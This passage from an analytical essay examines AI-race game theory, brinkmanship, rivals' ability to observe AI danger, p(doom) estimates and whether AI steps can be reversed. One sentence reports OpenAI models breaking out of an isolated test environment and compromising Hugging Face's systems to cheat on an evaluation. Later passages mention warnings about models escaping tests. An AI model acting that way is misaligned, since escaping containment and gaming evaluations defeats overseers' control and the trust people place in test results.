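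It falls from 1.25 to 0.625 if *D* is 5, and to zero if *D* is 10. If *D* is any higher, the player will hurry to deploy an AGI with no economic value to keep its rival from deploying first. Each player can easily believe it is the safer one. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, and expects even a limited AI disaster to make such players move faster.

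If a player instead thinks its rival's AGI would be safe with probability 0.9, its threshold rises from 2.5 when *D* is 10 to 13.75 when *D* is 100. So in this model, a larger catastrophe deters only a player that thinks its own AGI would be more dangerous than its rival's, and few developers are likely to think that.

Behaving recklessly to gain leverage can therefore backfire. The leading state wants its rival to decide that the race is too dangerous and sign an agreement. The rival may instead decide that the leading state can't be trusted with superintelligence, and speed up to build it first. In a nuclear crisis, by contrast, an adversary's recklessness is a reason to end the confrontation.

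### Would the rival deploy anyway?

Tan's result depends heavily on the assumption that if one player waits, the other deploys. The equations include no outcome in which nobody deploys. Tan defends the assumption by saying the race is already under way, so a player should take its opponent's acceleration as given.

Suppose instead that the rival deploys with probability *q* if the player waits, and that both get zero if nobody deploys. With *S* = 0, the player should deploy only if *V* exceeds [*I* + (1 − *q*)(1 − π)*D*] / π. The possible disaster, *D*, therefore affects the decision whenever the rival might hold back. In the example with *D* = 100, the threshold is still 1.25 if the rival is certain to deploy. A one-in-ten chance that the rival will hold back triples it to 3.75, and an even chance raises it to 13.75.

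Tan accepts a version of this point when discussing monitoring. If a player could verify that its rival was years away from being able to deploy, it could ignore the competition and wait for the survival threshold. But Tan expects good monitoring to become dangerous near the end of the race, because a lagging player that sees it is about to lose may rush to deploy an unsafe system.

The September 2026 calls for a slower pace are some evidence that developers would prefer to slow down together. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI companies all backed the idea, even if it meant less growth. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, add that any of the leading companies could in theory slow down alone, but that the companies' proposals depend on others joining in. These calls do not show what the other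 companies would do if one stopped on its own.

A company could test whether backing down removes the danger by trying it. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a leading company stop its research on new capabilities, move the staff to safety work and products, and resume training if its competitors do not follow. The company would lose some time but would not leave the race for good. If the others did follow, *q* would turn out to be lower than Tan assumes. Irving recognises that evidence about what competitors will do is usually ambiguous, and that companies tend not to act on ambiguous evidence.

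### Would the winner take everything?

Tan also assumes that the follower gets almost nothing. A follower that expects a larger share has less reason to hurry. In the worked example, the suicide region disappears once the follower can expect 40% of the AGI's value if *D* is 10, or almost 49% if *D* is 100. Tan therefore recommends agreements that oblige the winner to share its gains, and a financial penalty only for a developer that deploys without a safety certificate. This penalty would not cancel out, because the follower would not pay it.

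Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in an influential 2024 essay that the United States had to reach superintelligence before China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* questions whether America could do this without provoking a preventive war and then either intimidate China or disarm it at an acceptable cost. Fearon has similar doubts about disarming a well-prepared nuclear power. If these doubts are justified, a state with a secure second strike could lose the AI race and still keep its independence.

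That would weaken Tan's conclusion but not refute it. In the equations, losing to a safe AGI has a value of zero when *S* is 0, even though Tan describes it as a loss of sovereignty. A government that expected subjugation would give losing a negative value and deploy even sooner than the model predicts. A critic therefore has to show both that the winner's gains would be limited and that losing would be tolerable.

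### The prisoner's dilemma dispute

Much of the debate about racing is over whether it is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. The main alternative is a stag hunt, a coordination game in which each player prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only if the other races.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, shows how one game can turn into the other. In its model, two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to develop AGI gets *A* and the second gets *B*. If they move at the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents risks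 such as loss of control, misuse and conflict.

A country that accelerates while its rival does not gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and pays *c*. Mutual restraint is stable if *c* is larger than that gain. Take *A* = 10, *B* = 0 and *x* = 0.2, so that the gain is 3. One country's average payoffs are then:

| What the countries do | *c* = 1 | *c* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 5 | 5 |
| It accelerates alone | 7 | 3 |
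| Only its rival accelerates | 1 | −3 |
| Both accelerate | 4 | 0 |

When *c* is 1, accelerating is always better, and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. When *c* is 5, a country does better by holding back if its rival does too, so the danger has made an agreement possible. But mutual racing is also stable, because a country whose rival is already accelerating gains 3 by accelerating too, whatever the value of *c*. Abraham and colleagues agree with Tan on this point. Tan attributes their different conclusions to Abraham and colleagues modeling the choice before the race begins.

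*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar result with simpler payoffs. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get zero. If one side builds it, that side either wins or causes a catastrophe. The race stops being a prisoner's dilemma once the chance of catastrophe exceeds *W* / (*W* − *D*), where *W* is the value of winning and *D*, a negative number here, is the value of catastrophe. This threshold is 10% if catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The formula is the original critical risk with yielding worth zero, so the 1% matches the earlier example.

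The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety arguments, who says that a state can build nuclear weapons without firing them, whereas building AGI and "firing" it are the same act. Ash thinks a state loses if its rival secretly builds AGI and keeps control of it, so mutual deterrence could work only if the chance of doom were well above 50%. The post answers that the chance would need to be that high only if the harm from catastrophe were no greater than the benefit of winning. This is a fair reply about whether states could want an agreement, but it does not resolve Ash's worry about secrecy, and the post describes verification and assurance as the hard part.

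Another difficulty, raised by a commenter, is that a leader who hopes superintelligence will stop ageing may value it so much that racing could look attractive even at a high risk. The level of risk at which racing stops looking worthwhile depends on how decision-makers compare victory with catastrophe, which nobody can reliably measure.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) most clearly separates the case where a state's rival is also pausing from the case where the rival is racing. It assumes a 15% chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins, and calculates how bad a catastrophe must be before a state prefers to pause. For two evenly matched states, with a winner-takes-all prize and little uncertainty about the technology, the paper's formulas imply that a catastrophe must be about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good if the rival is pausing, and about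 8.9 times as bad if the rival is racing.

The danger still matters somewhat in the second case because a state that pauses might win anyway, and would then win safely. Under these assumptions, it keeps an 18% chance of winning, so pausing lowers the total risk from 15% to about 12.3%, which is more than four-fifths of the original. The remaining risk would be higher if a real pause left the state with no chance of winning.

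Other work broadly supports the conclusion that enough danger can make restraint rational. *The Manhattan Trap* describes the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state would cooperate if it trusted the other to do so. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries sabotage each other, and finds that adding cumulative existential risk to the model could create conditions for cooperation.

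Neither game gives a country much leverage from threatening to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, the country would race even after getting its concession, so its rival gains nothing by conceding. In a stag hunt, a country facing a restrained rival does better by holding back. When *c* is 5, it gets 5 by holding back and 3 by accelerating. Its rival can therefore show restraint, refuse every other demand, and still expect it to hold back. The threat to race is no more believable than Schelling's threat to tip over the boat. Adding danger gradually might make the threat believable, as it does in nuclear crises, but only if conceding then reduced the danger.

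### When a second racer adds danger

Game theorists often represent brinkmanship as a game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve but would rather swerve than crash. Abraham and colleagues consider this an unrealistic description of the AI race. They are right within their basic model, because a single accelerating country creates all of the danger, *c*. If the second country also accelerates, it removes the first one's head start but adds no danger.

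They acknowledge that the game would change if catastrophe were more likely with two countries accelerating than with one. Suppose the risk lowers payoffs by 1 when one country accelerates and by 6 when both do. With the other numbers unchanged, a country whose rival is accelerating gets 1 by holding back and −1 by accelerating too. It should now hold back, although it would have gotten 7 by accelerating alone. This is a game of chicken, and a country that could commit first to accelerating would gain leverage.

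So the prospects for brinkmanship depend on how much danger the second racer adds. It might add a good deal, because two uncontrolled systems give the world two chances of disaster unless the first superintelligence prevents any other from doing harm. The LessWrong post assumes that it would, but its writer accepts in a comment that if the loser's AI could still cause catastrophe, pausing might become the only stable outcome when the risk is high. Competition may also make the first racer less careful than it would be alone.

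Polborn models this second possibility. Each developer chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make a developer more likely to win, but past some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone. The risk of catastrophe depends only on the loosest restrictions any developer chooses. A developer that is more cautious than its rivals therefore gives up some of its chance of winning without making anyone safer, so it does better by loosening its restrictions to match theirs. In equilibrium all developers choose the same restrictions, and the developer that most wants to win determines how loose those restrictions can be.

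In Polborn's numerical example, the gain from winning is only a tenth as large as the loss from a catastrophe. With two developers and a moderate advantage for the stronger technology, the chance of catastrophe is still about 7%. If a technological edge counts for ten times as much in the contest, the chance is about 42%. Surprisingly, with ten developers the two figures fall to about 3% and 21%. More competitors reduce the danger because taking a little more risk is less likely to win the contest against nine rivals than against one, while dying in a catastrophe is just as bad for a developer in either case.

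A developer that tried to frighten its rivals by loosening its own restrictions would fail in this model, because they would loosen theirs too. Leaving the contest would reduce the danger more than staying in and being careful, because a developer with no rival left has already won and has no reason to run any risk. Polborn does not work through this case, but it follows from the model's assumptions when there are two developers. In the 7% example, each developer expects to lose slightly by competing, so it would rather leave and let the other win safely, but it would most like the other to leave, as in chicken. If the remaining developer in an AI race would really become careful, backing down would remove the danger almost as completely as it does in a nuclear crisis.

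### Racing that pays for itself

Whether the survivor would become careful depends on why it was taking risks. Polborn's developers loosen their restrictions only to beat each other, but real developers also race for money, investment and prestige. Huamani and Chan report that Anthropic and OpenAI have been heading towards potentially record-breaking stock market listings, although OpenAI has postponed its own, and that the White House has encouraged rapid progress for fear of losing ground to China. In the Council on Foreign Relations article *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin warns that the industry's incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. A company with these incentives would still need to satisfy customers and shareholders after its main competitor had gone.

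A second version of the model by Abraham and colleagues shows how much such rewards matter. In this version, the countries choose repeatedly and collect returns from ordinary AI progress in every round until AGI arrives. Restraint was stable in the earlier case with *c* = 5. But if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round and the countries cannot punish each other for speeding up, restraint in that case fails once accelerating alone brings in about 0.22 more per round than mutual restraint, which is small compared with the 10 at stake in being first.

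These rewards also make racing a poor sign of willingness to suffer. A government that puts its nuclear forces on alert gains little besides pressure on its adversary, so the adversary can infer that the government cares about the dispute. A company that trains a more powerful model also gets a product to sell. Suppose racing is worth 20 to a company, a catastrophe costs it 990, and it places no value on the concession it is demanding. Its critical risk is still 20/1,010, or almost 2%. Competitors who see it run a 1.5% risk therefore learn nothing about how much it wants the concession.

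The fact that developers are all racing does not show that racing is in their interest. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) compares them to cities dragging wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. A developer may accept a danger because it is resolute or because it does not understand the danger.

The same rewards make a promise to stop hard to believe. In the earlier example, even after competitors agreed to delay their models, the company threatening to cut its safety tests would still save money and time by cutting them. The competitors would have given up sales and could still be exposed to the untested system.

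## Whether rivals can see the danger and agree on its size

A company's competitors can hear it threaten to shorten its safety tests. They would find it much harder to tell how powerful the untested system is, how likely it is to do serious harm, and whether the company is really taking the risk to pressure them.

### Capability, danger and intent

The rival deciding whether to sign the leading state's treaty has the same problem. It needs to know whether the leading state's systems are strong enough for automated research to get out of hand, and it needs some idea of how likely automation is to end in catastrophe. It also needs to judge whether the leading state is raising the risk on purpose to get a signature or would have automated its research anyway.

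The threat fails if the rival misjudges how capable the systems are, how dangerous they are, or what causes the danger. A rival that thinks the systems are mediocre will expect them to do mediocre research. If it knows they are brilliant but trusts them to stay obedient, it will worry only about falling behind. And if it sees the capability and the danger but blames haste or carelessness, it has no reason to think that signing an agreement will help. It might do better to send its own safety research to the leading state.

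In a nuclear crisis, governments are mainly unsure about each other's resolve. Kennedy and Khrushchev each knew that the other had working nuclear weapons and what those weapons would do to a city. In AI competition, a rival could be unsure about the leading state's resolve, its capability and the size of the danger, which the leading state might not know either.

### What a rival can see of capability

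Capability should be the easiest of the three to observe, since governments have long spied on each other's weapons programmes. Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, describes one success in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. In 1949 the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan. Over the following days and weeks, British and American weather aircraft carrying paper filters collected radioactive samples. Some senior people in Washington still could not, or would not, believe that the American monopoly was over until they saw further intelligence.

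Rehman thinks superintelligence is unlikely to have anything like those filters. He doubts that either side would know when the other had crossed the threshold, or when AI systems had really begun to improve themselves. People might recognise superintelligence only gradually, especially if it did not match their idea of intelligence.

Jason Ross Arnold examines the problem in more detail in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). He is criticising MAIM, which requires a state to recognise a dangerous project in time to sabotage it, but anyone trying to judge a rival's AI would face the four difficulties he describes.

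Intelligence agencies may count the wrong things. They can track computing power, chips and data centres, but better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data may matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost considerably less than leading American ones and needed much less infrastructure. Its developers partly credited improved algorithms. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

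A laboratory might also make a breakthrough and use it, or lose control of it, before a foreign agency clearly understood its progress. The work is spread across many places. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, with several more in allied countries. Spying can also make the rivalry worse. An agent who learns how far a project has got can also steal what is needed to overtake it, and a state that expects spies has good reason to hide its progress or spread false information.

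These difficulties affect the two countries unequally. Arnold thinks China has the easier task because security at American laboratories is so lax. Chinese laboratories are probably harder to infiltrate, although leading Chinese companies increasingly publish their models, which gives outsiders some information. Beijing might therefore detect deliberate risk-taking by an American player more easily than Washington would detect it by a Chinese one.

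Poor visibility can lead to false alarms and missed warnings. In Arnold's example of a false alarm, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that it is surging ahead, when China is preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. American officials might then sabotage a harmless project and start a conflict. In his example of a missed warning, American agencies overlook a powerful new model design, and China reaches superintelligence first.

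Analysts can reduce false alarms by demanding stronger evidence, but they will then miss more of the dangerous projects. Suppose that one in twenty large computing projects is dangerous, and that analysts flag 90% of the dangerous ones but also 10% of the harmless ones. About two-thirds of their alarms will be false. Since missing a dangerous project could mean permanent domination by the rival, Arnold fears that states would feel pressure to attack on weak evidence.

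If a rival misses the warning, a player seeking leverage has put itself in danger for nothing. A false alarm might win the player a concession without any real risk, but it could also provoke an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but reply that these problems come with any race to superintelligence and are not specific to MAIM. They also say that in most projections automated AI research takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to react. Visibility could also improve through measures such as verifying chip locations and using AI to help inspect data centres. In September 2025 they thought that early work on such measures looked promising, but that states would not rush to adopt them without a strong reason.

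This is a reasonable defence of MAIM, but it does not help brinkmanship, which cannot work on a rival that sees too little of the danger. Verification would mostly reveal capability. Inspectors could count chips. They might also be able to check whether people still reviewed each stage of the research, which would give some clue to intent, but they could not measure the chance that the next system would escape control.

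### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

Even accurate knowledge of a rival's capability can do harm. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states competing to build a powerful but dangerous technology. Each state has a research capability, *x*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1, which is the probability that it avoids disaster if it wins. Safety slows a state down, so its performance in the race is *x* − *s*.

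Each state gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − η if its rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where η stands for enmity. When η is close to 1, a state thinks losing is almost as bad as a disaster.

The state that performs better is more likely to win, increasingly so the more decisive the race, measured by *m*. A state with a performance lead of *k* wins with probability 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*mk*</sup>). If its lead is 0.1, it has about a 52% chance of winning when *m* is 1, 73% when *m* is 10, and almost 100% when *m* is 100. In most cases, a more decisive race is more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to bring victory.

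If neither state knows even its own capability, the race is at least as safe as when each knows only its own. A state that cannot tell whether it is ahead or behind does not know whether cutting corners would help it, so it takes fewer risks.

Making both capabilities public can lead the states to take more care or less. If the capabilities are far apart, the leader can be careful and still win, and the laggard has little to gain from recklessness. If they are close, both states cut safety drastically to get ahead. In a completely decisive race, the leader wins with a safety level equal to the gap in capability divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. With η at 0.9, a gap of 0.9 or more makes the race completely safe. A gap of 0.45 leaves a 50% chance of disaster, and a gap of 0.09 leaves a 90% chance.

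Public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when luck plays a large part in who wins, but more dangerous in a highly decisive race between bitter rivals. In the paper's main simulation, where η is 0.9, the ranking reverses at about *m* = 6.

Emery-Xu and colleagues think that races become more decisive as research advances. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb could be built, and the American project increasingly put speed before safety. If AI is now at a similar stage, telling rivals exactly how close they are could make them more reckless.

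Exaggerating one's capability can also backfire. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues think he hoped the United States would give up the race and accept Soviet demands. Instead, the United States built missiles faster. When it learned in 1961 that the boast was false, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. A state that exaggerated its AI capability to look more dangerous might provoke the same response.

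In the model, states may not know how capable they are, but they always know exactly how much danger comes with each safety level. The model therefore leaves out uncertainty about the danger, which matters a great deal for AI.

### A danger that developers cannot measure

AI developers do not know how large the danger is. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems behave as people intend, wrote that AI could kill all humans and that the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports this and similar warnings from two of his colleagues, one of whom had just resigned. VandeHei and Allen call the warnings impossible to validate, but think it would be reckless to dismiss people who have seen unreleased models.

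OpenAI's Altman described developers as "sailing in unknown waters", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The company had already had an unpleasant surprise in July, when its models broke out of an isolated test environment and compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to cheat on an evaluation (Gunitsky, *We’re all going to die?*, 2026).

If the leading state automates a quarter of its research, it might have no way of finding out whether this adds 0.1 or 10 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. In that case, its rival couldn't find out either, whether by spying or by being shown all of the leading state's files.

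Like Schelling's climbers, AI rivals cannot measure their risk exactly. But both climbers can see the chasm, whereas one of the AI rivals may not believe the danger exists.

### The estimates of September 2026

People in the AI industry use "p(doom)" to mean their estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Hubinger's warning set off a public argument about these numbers, and journalists repeated many older estimates alongside the new ones. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) lists figures from above 0% to above 95%. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, went even lower and said there was no chance of an AI doomsday, according to *They must be doing it for ulterior reasons* (Hong, 2026). The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who thinks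 the chance of extinction is at least 10% and calls that "ridiculously high".

| Person | Estimate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | 0% | Hong |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Above 0% | Shendruk |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | The Jerusalem Post |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Above 10% within a decade | VandeHei and Allen |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10–20% | Axios |
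| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% | Shendruk |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX | 10–30% | Shendruk |
| Dan Hendrycks, Center for AI Safety | Above 80% | Shendruk |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, author | Above 95% | Shendruk |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | Axios |

These people are not all estimating the same thing. Axios notes that "doom" can mean human extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society, and most of the figures come without a date. Others don't give numbers. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. According to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

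Shendruk calls p(doom) a hunch expressed as a percentage. AI has never caused an extinction, so there is nothing to calculate a probability from, whereas weather forecasts rest on physics and centuries of records. She thinks averaging many experts' hunches does not help either. She describes an exercise in late 2022 in which 169 experts in AI and forecasting considered threats to humanity. In almost every group, estimates of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 ranged from 0% to about 75%. The highest group median was 4.75%, among specialists in existential risk.

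Hinton seems to agree with much of this, since he calls such estimates, including his own, wild guesses. Huang goes further in CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026) and dismisses the extinction predictions as unscientific. But the lack of data supports his 0% no better than it supports Hubinger's 10%.

Gunitsky, a political scientist, explains the difficulty by distinguishing risk from uncertainty. People facing a risk, as in a lottery, know the distribution of possible outcomes, while people facing uncertainty have no past cases from which to work it out. He puts existential threats in the second category. He does not object to percentages as long as everyone understands that they express personal confidence, but treating them like lottery odds creates what he calls an "illusion of precision". He stresses that the danger may still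 be real.

The critical-risk formula needs only subjective probabilities, because each player compares its own estimate with its own threshold and has to act on some estimate, however vague. This becomes a problem when two players disagree. Players who disagree about the odds of a die can count its faces, but Huang and Yampolskiy have no comparable way to settle an argument about the odds of an AI catastrophe.

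Money and politics also make agreement harder. VandeHei and Allen report criticism that Anthropic and OpenAI are exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and bring about regulation that would favour them. Huang sells the chips that their research requires. A rival could easily cite these interests as a reason to ignore what Huang or the two companies say about the danger.

### What disagreement does to a threat

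In Schelling's chess game with the die, both players knew the one-in-six odds. If Black thought the die might be harmless, White could no longer frighten Black just by crossing the centre line, even if White were terrified.

Black's doubts will also grow as the game goes on. Schelling's point that survivors of Russian roulette learn almost nothing holds only if they already know the odds. If Black initially thinks there is an even chance that the die is harmless, three safe rolls reduce Black's belief that it is dangerous from 50% to about 37%, and ten reduce it to about 14%. A player who gradually raised the risk of an AI catastrophe could therefore lose credibility with each safe week. The effect would be weaker if the rival thought each new system was more dangerous than the last, because surviving the old ones would then prove less.

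A high p(doom) does not make a rival easier to pressure, either. Some risk remains even if the rival yields, so a threat's force depends only on the risk that yielding would remove. With the earlier payoffs, a player should yield if refusing would lower its chance of survival by more than 1% of what it would be after yielding. A pessimistic government that expects a 20% chance of catastrophe if it signs the treaty and 20.4% if it refuses should refuse, because refusing would lower its chance of survival by only 0.5% (0.4/80). A more optimistic government that expects a 2% chance if it signs and 4% if it refuses should sign, because refusing would lower its chance of survival by about 2% (2/98).

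Even if two governments agreed on the probability of an AI catastrophe, they might disagree about how seriously to take a particular threat. One might believe that most of the danger came from automated research, and the other that it came from terrorists using published models. The leading state's plan to automate its research would greatly worry the first government, but the second might hardly care.

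### Doubters in China

The United States and China could disagree about the danger because they disagree about the technology. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will lead to superintelligence. An official with these doubts would expect an American effort to automate AI research with language models to fail, and so would not be alarmed by the threat of one. If the doubts are wrong and persist, American superintelligence could surprise China while it is working on other designs.

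Delaney expects China to follow American AI closely, and he thinks American security is too weak to prevent it. But he points out that predicting what an unprecedented technology will do is much harder than spying on its development. He gives about a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. This fear is mainly of American dominance, although he also mentions that an uncontrolled system could take power from both countries.

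Chinese officials showed more concern in September 2026. Gunitsky reports that the state security minister described American AI as a serious risk to Chinese infrastructure, and the country's internet regulator warned about advanced models escaping from test environments. The regulator's warning is more relevant to brinkmanship because it concerns developers losing control of their systems, while the minister's could apply to AI that follows American instructions. Neither warning shows that Chinese leaders expect current methods to produce superintelligence.

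A government that wanted leverage might therefore have to persuade its rival that the danger was real before threatening to increase it. Delaney lists raising China's awareness of AI risks among the policies that supporters of MAIM could pursue. But a rival could easily mistrust warnings from a government that wanted a concession.

### Hidden warheads in Cuba

Nuclear danger was partly hidden as well. During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials did not know that Soviet forces on the island had tactical nuclear warheads, meant for the battlefield. Kennedy's advisers were discussing an invasion, and the invading troops could have faced nuclear weapons they were not prepared for. American officials learned of the warheads only decades later.

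The warheads made an invasion far more dangerous, but they gave Khrushchev no leverage because Kennedy did not know about them. Brinkmanship was still possible because both leaders could see that any fighting might lead to nuclear war, even if they did not know every way it could happen.

The two governments could not reliably calculate the odds either. They had no earlier wars between nuclear powers to learn from, so by Gunitsky's definition they faced uncertainty rather than risk. A lack of data therefore does not by itself rule out leverage from AI danger.

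Still, Soviet commanders knew about the warheads, and Moscow could have told Washington at any time. An AI developer could similarly reveal a secret capability. But it could not reveal the chance of losing control of its next system if it did not know that chance, and its rival might not believe that this could happen.

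## Whether a dangerous step can be reversed

A rival will not make concessions to remove a danger that nobody can remove, even if it believes the danger is real. A player seeking leverage therefore has to create danger that falls once the rival concedes. The owner of Schelling's roulette box cannot switch it off, but the wheel stops once the adversary complies. With AI, the danger may stay high after a concession because of another country's project, as the residual-risk formula allows, or because the effects of the player's own step continue after everybody wants them to stop.

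### How the danger fell in 1962

Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba on 22 October 1962. Over the next few days, Soviet ships carrying military cargo stopped or turned back before they reached the American warships, which removed the most likely cause of a fight at sea. On 28 October Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles. Soviet crews dismantled them and shipped them home over the following weeks, while American aircraft and ships checked the cargo from outside.

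The American command for nuclear bombers and long-range missiles had gone to its second-highest level of alert, with some bombers in the air around the clock. It stood down in November. Kennedy lifted the blockade that month, after Khrushchev also agreed to remove light bombers from Cuba. By early December the Soviet Union had taken home even the tactical warheads that American officials did not know about, and by the following spring the United States had removed its missiles from Turkey.

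These measures reduced the risk of war in different ways. With the ships gone, no captain had to decide whether to fire. Without missiles in Cuba, Kennedy's advisers had little reason to press for an invasion. Lower alert levels made it less likely that an accident or a false alarm would set off an attack.

The American and Soviet arsenals remained dangerous after the Cuban missile crisis. That danger had given neither leader leverage in October 1962, because Khrushchev could not end it by withdrawing from Cuba.

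### Danger that ends and danger that accumulates

A crisis adds danger only while it lasts. Suppose the chance of disaster is 1% a day. Over 13 days, the usual length given for the Cuban missile crisis, the total risk is 1 − 0.99<sup>13</sup>, or 12.2%. If one side concedes after five days, the total is 4.9%.

Now suppose a developer releases an AI model that makes weapons easier to build, and this adds half a percentage point of risk a year for 25 years. The total risk is 1 − 0.995<sup>25</sup>, or 11.8%, almost the same as for the full crisis. It stays at 11.8% even if a rival gives the developer what it wants after five years.

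| | Crisis, 1% a day for 13 days | Permanent step, 0.5% a year for 25 years | The same step, if a concession undoes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk with no concession | 12.2% | 11.8% | 11.8% |
| Total risk with a concession after five days or five years | 4.9% | 11.8% | 2.5% |
| Risk still ahead at that point if the target refuses | 7.7% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Risk still ahead at that point if the target concedes | 0% | 9.5% | 0% |

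The last two rows matter most to the target, since danger it has already survived should not affect its choice. On the fifth day of the crisis, conceding would reduce its risk from 7.7% to zero. In the fifth year after the release, its risk is 9.5% whether or not it concedes, so it should refuse even a small demand. The slower pace does not explain this result, because the same slow danger would provide leverage if a concession could end it.

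The hazard from a released model would probably change over 25 years. It might rise as people found new uses for the model, or fall as defences improved. Hendrycks and colleagues mention one such defence, in which companies that make synthetic DNA check orders for known pathogens. A worried rival could pay for such defences without giving the developer anything, so improving them would not restore the lost leverage.

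### Which AI steps can be undone

AI steps range from those that a developer can undo in seconds to those that nobody can undo at all.

| Step | How to undo it | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Pause the run or delete the model | Lessons learned, and anything the model did outside its test environment |
| Offering a hosted model | Take it offline | Whatever customers made with it or copied from it |
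| Making an economy or army depend on AI | Retrain people and rebuild older systems over years | Lost skills and a weaker position |
| Releasing a model's weights | No known way | Every downloaded copy |
| Publishing a method | No known way | The knowledge |

A training run takes place in data centres that the developer controls, so the developer can stop it, save a copy of the model and decide later whether to continue.

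Customers use a hosted model over the internet while the weights stay on the developer's machines. OpenAI says it can already take such models offline, according to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026). Withdrawing the model would not erase the code or plans that people had already produced with it. Some customers might also have used its answers to train a model that imitates it (distillation). OpenAI looks for this and other abuses after a release, according to a Japanese report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

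Dependence on AI builds up without any single decision to make it permanent. An army that uses AI to coordinate its forces could in theory go back to human staff officers, but after ten years it might have few who still knew how to do the work, and its rivals would keep their own systems. Hendrycks and colleagues consider AI-enabled weapons increasingly essential to military strength, and they think automated labour could become the source of economic competitiveness. If they are right, a state would have to weaken itself to end its dependence on AI, and a rival could hardly expect it to do so in return for an ordinary concession.

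After a developer releases a model's weights, it can delete its own copy and forbid further use, but other people will still have theirs. *Frontier AI regulation* (2023) warned that it is difficult to stop a model's capabilities from spreading. So a weak state that threatens to publish a model for designing pathogens has leverage only until it does so. After that, lifting sanctions would not make richer countries any safer. Before publication, the state faces the original credibility problem, because other countries may doubt that it would deliberately do something that would also endanger its own people.

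A published method may be even harder to contain than weights, since people can remember it and pass it on. It is dangerous only to the extent that someone has the computing power to use it, so governments could limit the harm by tracking advanced chips, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, though the method would still be public.

The leading state's threat to automate its AI research combines several of these steps. If its rival signs the treaty, the leading state can bring back human reviewers and end the danger from unsupervised research, but it will still have whatever methods and systems the research has produced. Suppose refusing to sign leaves the rival with a 3% chance of catastrophe. With a critical risk of 1%, the rival should sign if signing removes the whole 3%. If the new methods and systems account for 2.5 of the 3 percentage points, signing removes only half a point and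 the rival should refuse. The leading state therefore has the most leverage early, before its automated research has discovered much.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI interrupted its most advanced work twice in 2026, which is the best evidence so far that a developer can stop a dangerous step. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results.

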